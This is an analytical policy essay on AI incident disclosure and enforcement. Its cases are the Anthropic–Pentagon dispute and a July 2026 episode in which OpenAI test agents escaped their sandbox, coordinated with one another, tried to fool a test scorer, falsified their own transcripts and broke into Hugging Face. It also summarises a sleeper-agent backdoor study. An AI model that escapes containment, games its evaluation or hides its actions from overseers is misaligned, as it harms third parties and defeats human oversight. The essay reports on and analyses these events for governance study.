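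The rulings do not strictly contradict each other, since the two statutes define the risk differently, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under the narrower one. In practice, the appeals court's reading matters more to the Pentagon's other suppliers. CCIA, a technology trade group, complains in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision leaves contractors uncertain about what counts as a risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the court would probably agree to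 rehear it. The full court had overturned panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Whether a developer's influence is a safeguard or a risk

The main issue in the dispute was how much control a developer keeps over a model after delivering it. Judge Lin's order describes three kinds of protection in the commercial version of Claude. These protections work very differently on the Pentagon's systems.

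| Form of influence | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov on Pentagon systems |
|---|---|---|
| Training that shapes what the model will do | Set by Anthropic | Set by Anthropic, in each new model |
| Live monitoring | Can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene | Records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see, and cannot intervene |
| Usage policy | A contract, with monitoring to support it | A contract only |

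Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts or change a model it has delivered. By technical means, it can influence only how the next version behaves, and the Pentagon can test that version before using it.

Those tests might miss hidden behaviour. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained a model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when they gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and a tester who never tried 2024 would have approved the model. This result gives the government's worry about poisoned updates some technical basis, but the worry applies equally to every supplier, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than other opaque models.

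A better argument for the Pentagon's position concerns reliability rather than sabotage. An officer who relies on a model during an operation needs to know that it will do the job, and a model trained on broad principles may refuse in a situation that nobody anticipated. Thayer, who also filed a brief supporting the government, makes this case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), objecting to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". In addition, no voter chose a private company's limits, and another developer could set limits for worse reasons than Anthropic's.

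The developer may know better than the customer where the model fails. Amodei told the Pentagon that the proposed limits were based on knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", not on doubts about how officials ran their operations. Deeks argued in a 2020 article that technology companies can also stand in for a public that cannot see what secret agencies do. When inspectors general and committees are weak, a supplier's refusal may be one of the few remaining checks.

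If a supplier declares that its model will refuse certain tasks, and the customer's tests confirm it, the customer can plan around the refusal or buy another product. A hidden limit would be much more dangerous, whatever the motive, because the customer would discover it only when the model refused. Anthropic had declared its limits and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. At the hearing in May, its lawyer argued that the Pentagon could simply choose not to buy the model, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The appeals court replied that Claude was also inside many contractors' products, and that ending its use altogether was quicker than investigating each one.

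The majority's reading of the 2018 law gives little weight to this difference, which could affect what suppliers disclose. A developer may still warn the Pentagon that its model is unreliable at choosing targets, but it risks exclusion if it also forbids that use. A cautious supplier may therefore give the warning and leave the decision to the customer.

Infrastructure operators also have to weigh fast updates against stability. A power company benefits if the developer can add a filter within minutes of discovering a new attack, but it does not want the software that controls a turbine to change without notice. It can accept urgent fixes to the office chatbot automatically and insist on a fixed, tested version for the turbine. The Pentagon's arrangement for Claude Gov was close to the fixed version. It protected military secrets and prevented outside interference, but it also left Anthropic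 without logs to examine. If Claude Gov contributed to a strike on the wrong building, Anthropic would learn of it only if the Pentagon told the company or the news got out.

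## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 and what had to be reported

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had built the models, ran the test and kept the logs, yet it took about a week to realise that its own agents were the intruders. California's reporting law had been in force for six months, but it was unclear whether the law applied. Most of what the public knows therefore comes from documents the two companies chose to publish and from an outside inquiry OpenAI invited.

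### Who knew what, and when

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can attack software. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Most of the agents ran on a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. The dates below come mainly from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August.

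| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training exchange messages and reach the internet, both against the rules | A team at OpenAI sees some of this |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about agents taking ExploitGym | On-call staff investigate and advise that the test can go on |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of an internal service | OpenAI tells the maker of the software about a flaw on 6 July and restarts its cyber tests on 7 July |
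| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects and stops them; OpenAI does not notice |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent attacked it | The public |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks whether the attack affected its data | Hugging Face |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents with the attack | OpenAI tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI says its models were responsible | The public |
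| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish separate reports | The public |

OpenAI's staff had seen parts of the problem before the intrusion. On 27 June, responders worked out that agents in the test were passing messages to one another. Eight days later, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for handling incidents still did not know about the messages. Staff repaired the damaged service and resumed testing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) cited the August report as evidence that the company had missed several chances to act. OpenAI's technical report concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, says "should have". The difference in wording might matter to a court deciding whether the company was negligent.

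In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". This was true of the activity on OpenAI's own network, but a reader could easily conclude that the company had also detected the attack on Hugging Face. According to the August chronology, OpenAI linked the two four days after Hugging Face's notice, and only after the companies compared the stolen credentials each had found. Still, it told the public within a day of making that link.

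The statement also said that the agents had been looking for answers to the test. The outside investigators later concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's August summary still calls the search for solutions a primary driver, so the two accounts differ at least in emphasis. Reports of the attack's length and scale have also varied. Early coverage described thousands of actions within hours, California's later lawsuit put the attack at about two and a half days, and Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, counted about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. Some of these figures may differ because they were measured from different starting points.

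On 24 July, as AI executives demanded more detail, OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no release date, according to Fortune (2026). On 28 July it added to its statement that the agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. OpenAI dated its updates of 28 July, 29 July and 26 August, but a note on the same page promising the technical report was undated and later disappeared. Hugging Face published a 23-page account of its own that week, Fortune (2026) reported.

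Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, compared the reports. OpenAI's 37 pages were almost entirely prose, while Hugging Face included code and evidence from its systems. OpenAI also left out the exact instructions it had given the agents, so readers cannot judge how strongly the wording of the task pushed the agents towards cheating.

### Whether it was a critical safety incident

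California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same words, though only California's law was in force in July 2026. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, lists the four categories. An event counts if:

- somebody gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this leads to death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
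- the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer in a way that meets several further conditions.

The categories for weights and loss of control don't apply because nobody was hurt, and the harm to Hugging Face was far below the law's thresholds for a catastrophic risk. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* notes that legislators added the injury requirement for loss of control in the final amendments. Under the earlier wording, it would have been much harder for OpenAI to argue that it had nothing to report.

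That leaves the deception category, which has three elements. Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined each in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, written for the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, soon after OpenAI's first statement.

| Element | For coverage | Against coverage |
|---|---|---|
| The model uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring | Agents got round OpenAI's restrictions and tried to falsify records of what they had done | They mostly wanted to fool a test scorer, which may not count as a control or as monitoring |
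| This happens outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" | ExploitGym tests skill at attacking software, not deception or attacks on real companies | OpenAI had told the agents to hack and had removed safeguards for that purpose |
| It demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Hundreds of agents attacked a real company without human direction | No one was injured and the financial harm was limited |

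Arnold and Llerena thought that the first two elements were arguably met and that the catastrophic-risk element was the hardest to satisfy. They concluded that it was unclear whether the law covered the incident. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* stated flatly that the law did not require a report, but it described the law as covering only death, injury and catastrophic harm, which leaves out the deception category. It also said that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but the exclusion applies only to tests designed to elicit the behaviour in question.

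The August reports strengthen the case on deception. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide anything. Investigators later found that agents had put a lot of work into altering or deleting their own transcripts. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained falsified entries, all of them small experiments. The agents did this to avoid being marked down for cheating if the scorer read the transcripts. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check the transcripts, so the effort was pointless. The law is unclear on whether an attempt to deceive counts if there was nothing to subvert.

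OpenAI's statements support both sides of the argument over catastrophic risk. It called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that capable agents can now take dangerous actions that no human directed. But it also reported that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test can fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software that ChatGPT's users get. If the law addresses the risk from released products, the intrusion demonstrated little. But its rules on internal use suggest that it addresses models inside the company, in which case the ChatGPT figure is irrelevant because the agents were working without those protections. Even then, a court would have to accept that a limited break-in can demonstrate a much larger danger, and no court has ruled on that.

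### Which authorities knew

Several authorities knew about the intrusion, but public accounts do not show whether any received a formal report under California's law. According to KQED, OpenAI told Bloomberg it had been in contact with law enforcement and other government bodies. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that OpenAI noticed its agents' activity only well after the FBI had heard about the attack. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, reportedly said his office had been involved "since the start".

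Unlike a telephone call to the FBI, a filing with Cal OES would have to state why the event met the legal definition. Because California keeps such filings confidential, outsiders may never learn whether OpenAI made one as a precaution. On 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) sent OpenAI a letter on behalf of several states, and Alabama and California later issued subpoenas.

The European rules fit the event better. OpenAI has signed the Code of Practice, which gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, even if no one is injured. Counting from 20 July, when OpenAI linked the attack to its agents, the deadline would have been 25 July.

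OpenAI could have made two arguments against reporting. First, the AI Act applies to models that a company offers in Europe, and the prototype behind about 95 percent of the agents was never on sale anywhere, although GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part, was. Second, the Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights, and OpenAI could say that the theft of limited internal data fell short. These arguments would probably be weaker than its arguments in California, since a cyberattack on another company is close to the centre of what the Code covers. Any report would have gone confidentially to the AI Office, which could not yet fine anyone in July.

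### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, to examine the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail.

| Subject | Terms |
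|---|---|
| Period covered | 26 June to 13 July, as set by OpenAI |
| Questions | Seven, including which models took part, what they did, how they cooperated, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions |
| Left out | Earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the quality of its safeguards, its response and its planned fixes |
| Publication | OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public, but the investigators could describe the scope and terms |
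| Payment | No fee, but free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000 |

The original plan was for two days on site, from 29 to 31 July. The investigators began with about 285 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After a second visit in early August, the investigators pointed out that the set was incomplete. OpenAI then ran a simpler and broader search, and for the last visit, on 15 and 16 August, it supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were in the earlier set. In all, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers.

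The investigators write that each return visit led them to revise the report significantly. If the inquiry had ended on schedule, it would have relied on a sample that the company under investigation chose. OpenAI deserves credit for extending the inquiry, but the investigators had no right to insist on an extension.

They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another and that about 700 of these had joined the attack. Some agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and went ahead anyway. OpenAI's account adds that others refused to take part. These details are much more useful to someone designing safeguards than a statement that "the model" misbehaved, because they suggest that agents can draw one another into conduct that some would not have started alone.

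The investigators handled redactions better than most published audits do. Their private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of these in the public version, and the investigators replaced some of the others with labeled paraphrases. According to a notice on the cover, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the investigators' conclusions, except where the text indicates otherwise.

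The limits on the investigators' scope matter more than the redactions. A regulator, or a customer deciding whether to trust OpenAI with its network, would want to know why the company restarted the tests on 7 July and whether its new safeguards are good enough. The investigators could not examine either question, and they did not see OpenAI's report before it was published. The public has only OpenAI's own account of the warning signs and the response.

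The investigators acknowledge weaknesses in their work. They could not question the prototype, which OpenAI had locked away, or search the company's systems themselves. Many of the transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so they had AI agents do much of the reading. The agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They made errors, some of which went unnoticed for some time. In one case, an agent described a deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. The investigators could not rule out that the model had lied to them. Using another developer's model for part of the reading would have provided a check, though OpenAI might have objected to sending its transcripts to a competitor.

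### The comparison with air-crash investigation

Aviation has a stricter way of investigating failures. When an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency, takes charge of the flight recorders and can subpoena documents and witnesses. The airline and the manufacturer lend experts, but the board decides what to examine and writes its own findings, so an airline cannot exclude its maintenance or its response to earlier warnings. The OpenAI inquiry was weak by comparison, because the company chose the investigators, the dates and the subjects, and could remove its secrets from the text.

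The main reply is that OpenAI did not have to let anybody in, and if the first company to open its records is treated harshly, the next may keep its records closed. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this concern affected some of their judgement calls on editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. Arnold and Llerena similarly argue that while reporting is voluntary, companies that share information attract more scrutiny than those that stay silent. The footnote supports both sides of the argument. Harsh treatment may well deter openness, but investigators who need a company's goodwill also feel pressure to be gentle.

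Aviation eases this conflict by separating investigation from blame. American law bars using the board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Pilots can also report mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. Crash investigations are compulsory, and these protections encourage pilots to report near misses as well. A similar rule for AI could protect what a developer tells safety investigators while still letting prosecutors collect the same facts by other means.

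The analogy is weaker for discovery, because everyone knows when an airliner has crashed, but an AI agent can enter and leave a company's systems without anyone noticing. OpenAI's openness in July was also less voluntary than it may seem. By 20 July, Hugging Face had already found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation and might have identified OpenAI without being told. As in the Cruise case, the victim's side held evidence that the company did not control. A developer whose agents broke into a less watchful organisation would be much more tempted to say nothing.

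### Other disclosures, and why they do not give a rate

Escaped agents had other targets besides Hugging Face. On 20 July, a day before its statement about Hugging Face, OpenAI described another model that had left its test environment and posted on GitHub, a code-sharing site, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) lists the cases that followed.

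| Developer | Incident | How the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models hacked three organisations during testing | The company announced it |
| Meta | A model reached the internet and hacked another company | The company announced it about a week after Anthropic |
| Google | A model hacked three companies in May | The company confirmed it after *The Wall Street Journal* asked |
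| OpenAI | An agent entered an Australian portal for health statistics on 18 June | Australia's prime minister announced it and complained of the delay |
| OpenAI | Agents used US government websites in unexpected ways | The company announced it after a review |

The UK AI Security Institute published its own incident report on unsanctioned behaviour by agents during cyber tests. Wijk and colleagues cite it as evidence that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards. Such problems can therefore arise at government testers as well as developers, and a reporting duty that binds only developers could miss them.

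In July, KQED warned that the silence of Google, Meta and others did not mean that they had no such incidents. By the end of September, both companies had disclosed one. It is tempting to count the cases and compare developers, but the number that becomes public depends on three things:

published incidents = actual incidents × share detected × share disclosed

Suppose one developer has 10 incidents, detects nine and publishes all nine. Another has 30, detects 12 and publishes three. Judged by published incidents, the first developer appears three times as dangerous as the second, although it had a third as many incidents. Likewise, a burst of announcements after July may mean that companies had begun to search their old logs rather than that agents had become worse.

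Calculating a failure rate also requires the number of test runs. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Eighty failures in 8,000 runs would be 1 percent, while 80 in 8 million would be one in 100,000. Neither the number of runs nor a common definition of losing control is public.

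OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests, and about 700 attacked Hugging Face. It is unclear whether to count this as one incident or 700, but the agents influenced one another, so these were not 700 independent failures. The cases at Anthropic, Meta and Google are also linked, because all three companies were using the same outside testing firm, Irregular. According to Irregular, the Meta case involved a fault in the test environment that Anthropic had already disclosed. Treating the Meta and Anthropic cases as independent evidence would therefore overstate how much they show about the models.

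### What a better incident report would contain

A formal report to California would have given officials very little information, since the law requires little more than a short statement of what happened. OpenAI and the outside investigators voluntarily published well over 100 pages. In this case, the gap in the law deprived the public of less information than one might expect, but only because the companies were willing to publish.

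Arnold and Llerena argue that the legal test works backwards. A developer must first establish that its model was deceptive and that catastrophic risk has increased, although an incident report is supposed to help officials find out such things. They would instead require a report when an event is unexpected, reveals advanced abilities in a field such as cyberattacks, or exposes a failure of safety or security. Theft of a model and loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt. The report would cover, among other things:

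- how and when the developer detected the event, and how long it took to stop it;
- whether similar events had happened before;
- how quickly the developer told the people affected;
- how the system differed from the public version;
- when the developer plans to use the model again, and with what safeguards.

If one developer has lost control of agents more than 80 times, a broad reporting trigger could overwhelm a small state office with minor cases and take engineers away from urgent repairs. Arnold and Llerena suggest a brief notice at first, with a full report after the developer has dealt with the problem or if officials ask for one. Less serious events could go into periodic summaries. If developers also had to state how many tests they had run, officials could calculate how often these events occur per test.

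When a reporting deadline starts matters more than how long it is. If the agents' activity in June had been reportable, a 15-day deadline running from the alert of 27 June would have ended on 12 July, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face. A 72-hour deadline would have ended on 30 June, a week before OpenAI restarted its tests, and a capable official might have asked whether restarting them was safe. But either deadline would have helped only if the clock started when the on-call staff learned of the activity. If it starts when senior managers understand an event, a company with poor internal communication gets more time to report.

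OpenAI now expects staff responding to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company also says that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. But OpenAI already knew the features of this attack when it made that assessment, so the system may do worse against a new one. A reporting law could require developers to record each severe alert and who decided to let the work continue. Investigators would then have evidence about decisions such as the one on 27 June, which the outside inquiry barely covered.

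Reports also have to reach people who can use them. California allows its officials to pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, according to Counsel Stack, a legal database. That list does not include companies the same agents might attack next. Hugging Face needed to know which credentials the agents had stolen, and the operators of the other four services needed to know that agents had accessed their customers' accounts. OpenAI told Hugging Face directly and said it would keep notifying the other services, but California's reporting rules did not require it to warn any of them.

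## Who can punish a missing or false disclosure

California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on 16 November 2026. The title page of its complaint cites state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53, which the state wrote for frontier developers. SB 53 and the similar laws in New York and Illinois cap fines at a few million dollars and cover a short list of failures. Older laws against deception allow much larger penalties, but mostly when a company has made a misleading statement, so they are much less useful against a company that stays silent.

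### Enforcers under the state frontier laws

The penalty clause of SB 53, the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, covers four failures by a large frontier developer:

- not publishing or sending a required document;
- making a false or misleading statement that the law forbids;
- not reporting a critical safety incident;
- not following its own framework.

Fines under SB 53 depend on how serious the violation is, up to $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can sue for them. The penalty clause sets no fine for smaller frontier developers that hide an incident, although the law requires them to report incidents too.

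Cal OES, the emergency office that receives the reports, cannot fine anyone. It has hired at least one AI researcher, who contributed to the report by Ziosi and colleagues on implementing SB 53. Two other contributors have joined Anthropic and OpenAI, so the state is recruiting from the same small pool as the companies it oversees.

Anyone who reads a company's documents can spot some violations. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes a complaint by the Midas Project, the group that had questioned the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. In May 2026 OpenAI published the framework that SB 53 requires, promising to rate each new model from one to three on four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Midas Project found no such ratings for the next three releases, including GPT-6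 Astra. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied, and that its older Preparedness Framework, which it had used to assess the models, was still the foundation of its approach. The Midas Project said that framework has no category for loss of control. If a court found one violation for each release, the fines could reach $3 million.

Under New York's law, which starts in January 2027, the state's attorney general can sue over missing reports and false statements. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will register large developers and publish annual reports on AI safety risks, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*.

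Both bodies are still hiring and organising. The office got its first full-time employee in September, according to Spangler (2026) in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. On 17 November Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the law, and by then the office had opened registration, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests passing confidential reports to other states through a platform that financial regulators already use. This would help states without their own AI specialists.

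Illinois has the same fines as New York, and only its attorney general can seek them, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Developers will send incident reports to both the attorney general and the state's emergency agency, and the public will also be able to report incidents. The Illinois attorney general will therefore have evidence that California's has to request from another office. Developers may also write more guarded reports because the attorney general can sue them.

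### Consumer-protection law

States without a frontier AI law can still investigate a developer for misleading the public. In early August 2026, 15 attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve all records of the Hugging Face attack, including notes an agent had left itself about escaping its controls (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). They believed OpenAI might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Alabama announced its own investigation on 24 August. Members of a US Senate subcommittee also sent questions to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*, but Congress cannot fine a company.

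Many of these offices were already looking at OpenAI for other reasons. At least eight states have sued it over ChatGPT's effects on children and vulnerable adults, according to the Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Florida's suit, filed in June, also names Altman as a defendant.

California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI assured the public it tested models under strict control and constant oversight, while its agents were escaping and misusing other organisations' computers. The state also argues that testing dangerous models this way is a public nuisance, a doctrine that lets a court stop conduct that endangers a community. It wants an order changing OpenAI's practices, repayment of money that people lost, and $2,500 per violation from each defendant (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face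 and other incidents*). OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified, and pointed to its published reports and stronger safeguards.

A fine of $2,500 per violation can add up to much more than a fine of $1 million, depending on how a court counts violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, based on roughly 240,000 violations at $1,250 each. If a court counted a misleading safety claim once for each of a million customers who relied on it, the maximum would be $2.5 billion per defendant, although the constitutional ban on excessive fines would probably reduce the total.

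The attorney general can also subpoena documents, but a subpoena does not guarantee useful answers. The California Attorney General's Office complains that OpenAI responded with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. When the state and a company disagree about what the company must hand over, the state has to ask a judge to decide, which gives the company more time.

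The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive or unfair practices nationwide, and can demand documents and testimony before it sues. It has used this power to subpoena Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents. It usually cannot fine a company for a first deception. It normally has to obtain an order against the company first, and can then seek up to $53,088, at the 2025 rate, for each violation of that order. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 for breaking a 2012 privacy order. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court closed the agency's main route for recovering money for consumers.

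### The European AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office has the strongest formal powers. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and obtain access to a model to test it. It can also require a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that breaks the rules deliberately or negligently, refuses access, or gives misleading answers can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

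Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and consider its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change a fine. A case that began in August would be unlikely to end in a fine by December. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

| Enforcer | What it can demand | Largest fine | Position in early December 2026 |
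|---|---|---|---|
| California's attorney general, under SB 53 | Documents, by subpoena | $1 million per violation | Law in force since January |
| California's attorney general, under unfair-competition law | Documents, by subpoena | $2,500 per violation for each defendant | Sued OpenAI on 16 November |
| New York's attorney general and new AI office | Registration, incident reports, further reports under new rules | $1 million, then $3 million | Registration open; law starts in January 2027 |
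| Illinois's attorney general | Incident reports; redacted audit reports from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million | Law starts in January 2027 |
| European Commission's AI Office | Documents, access to models, safeguards, withdrawal | 3% of turnover, or €15 million if higher | Powers four months old |
| FTC | Documents and testimony | Usually none at first; $53,088 per violation of an order | Subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI |

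### When a fine is large enough to deter

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker set out the arithmetic of punishment. If a company cares only about money, a fine deters it from hiding something when

*p* × *F* > *G*

where *p* is the chance that someone discovers and proves the violation, *F* is the fine and *G* is the gain from silence.

Suppose a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue learns just before a release that a safeguard has failed a test. Reporting the failure would delay the release and cost $50 million in profit. SB 53 caps the penalty for a false report at $1 million, so the developer would be $49 million better off lying even if it were certain to be punished. If the penalty were instead 3 percent of annual revenue, or $1.5 billion, lying would lose money on average if the chance of punishment were above about 3.3 percent (50/1,500).

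Under SB 53, honest disclosure would make financial sense only if the developer expected fines for at least 50 separate violations. Under New York's scale, the threshold would be 18 violations, because each one after the first can cost $3 million. The European percentage is also a maximum. If the Commission fined the company a tenth of that maximum, or $150 million, honest disclosure would make financial sense only if the chance of punishment exceeded one in three.

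California also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices it calls risky. Taking away the gain sounds like a complete answer, but a company that hides something may never face a court. With profits added to SB 53's $1 million fine, the condition becomes

*p* × ($50 million + $1 million) > $50 million

so punishment would have to be more than 98 percent certain.

If a company would be fined $1 million whether it confessed to a violation or was caught, hiding the violation would cost less on average, because investigators might never find it. If confessing halved the fine, it would cost less than hiding only when the chance of discovery was above 50 percent. SB 53 ties the fine to the severity of the violation but does not promise a lower fine for confessing.

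These calculations leave out customers' reactions, court orders and the many managers who obey the law because it is the law. Large fines, however, strengthen a developer's incentive to keep its framework vague. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. A legislature that agrees might reasonably start with small fines, but it should not expect them to make a very large company disclose a secret that would be expensive to reveal.

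### Investors, customers, insurers and government buyers

Shareholders may soon be able to claim far more than $1 million from a frontier developer. Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can recover losses if the company's registration statement contained a material falsehood or omitted a required material fact. They do not have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. If a company sold $20 billion of shares and news of a hidden safety failure cut their value by 10 percent, the claims could reach $2 billion.

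Outside that document, silence carries less legal risk. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors cannot use a central part of the main anti-fraud rule to sue over pure silence, though they can sue over half-truths. A developer therefore takes a legal risk if it reports "no evidence of deception" while leaving out the test that found some, but it may avoid that risk by publishing nothing.

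A company can also be sued over statements on its website. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued SolarWinds, a software company that Russian hackers had breached, over its claims about security. In July 2024 a judge dismissed most of the case but allowed claims over a security statement on the company's website to proceed. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025. The ruling still suggests that investors in a publicly traded AI developer could sue over a false system card, which is a much more detailed statement of the same kind.

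Listed companies must also disclose a material cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The rule concerns threats to the company's own systems, so it may not cover an attack on another company such as Hugging Face. But OpenAI's agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems. According to Axios, they read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator access to part of its cloud infrastructure. A listed company would have had to decide without unreasonable delay whether that breach was material.

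Members of the public have fewer options. New York and Illinois expressly bar individuals from suing under their frontier laws. California's law, SB 53, contains no such bar, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, though only the attorney general can seek its fines. A customer who lost money because of a breach of SB 53 might sue under the state's unfair-competition law, but the courts have not settled whether this would work. People can also sue for negligence and use a developer's own framework to show which precautions it thought necessary. If a judge lets the case proceed, they can obtain unpublished internal documents. They must usually prove that they were harmed themselves, so they generally cannot sue over a near miss.

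An insurer can ask about safeguards before it agrees to cover a company, and can cancel the policy if the answers were false. In 2022 Travelers went to court to cancel a manufacturer's cyber policy because the manufacturer had misstated where it used multi-factor authentication, a login check that requires more than a password. The manufacturer agreed to give up the policy. An AI developer that misdescribed its monitoring could lose its cover in the same way, just when it needed to use it. But since January 2026 American insurers have also been able to use standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies, and an insurer that excludes this risk has no reason to check what the developer says about it.

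Under the US False Claims Act, a contractor that lies to get paid by the federal government can owe three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each false claim. A private person, often an employee, can start the case and normally receives between 15 and 30 percent of the money recovered. Aerojet Rocketdyne, which makes rocket engines, paid $9 million in 2022 to settle allegations that it had misrepresented its cybersecurity in federal contracts. The former employee who brought the case received $2.61 million. A government can also stop buying from a company. The Pentagon did this with Anthropic, though over limits that Anthropic had openly declared rather than a missing or false disclosure.

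### Whistleblowers

Detection depends heavily on insiders. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Of the cases that outsiders or staff brought to light, employees revealed 17 percent, more than auditors or the SEC did. In health care, where False Claims Act rewards are common, the employees' share was 41 percent. Insiders may matter even more in AI, because outsiders cannot see which test runs a developer left out or read its summaries of internal risks.

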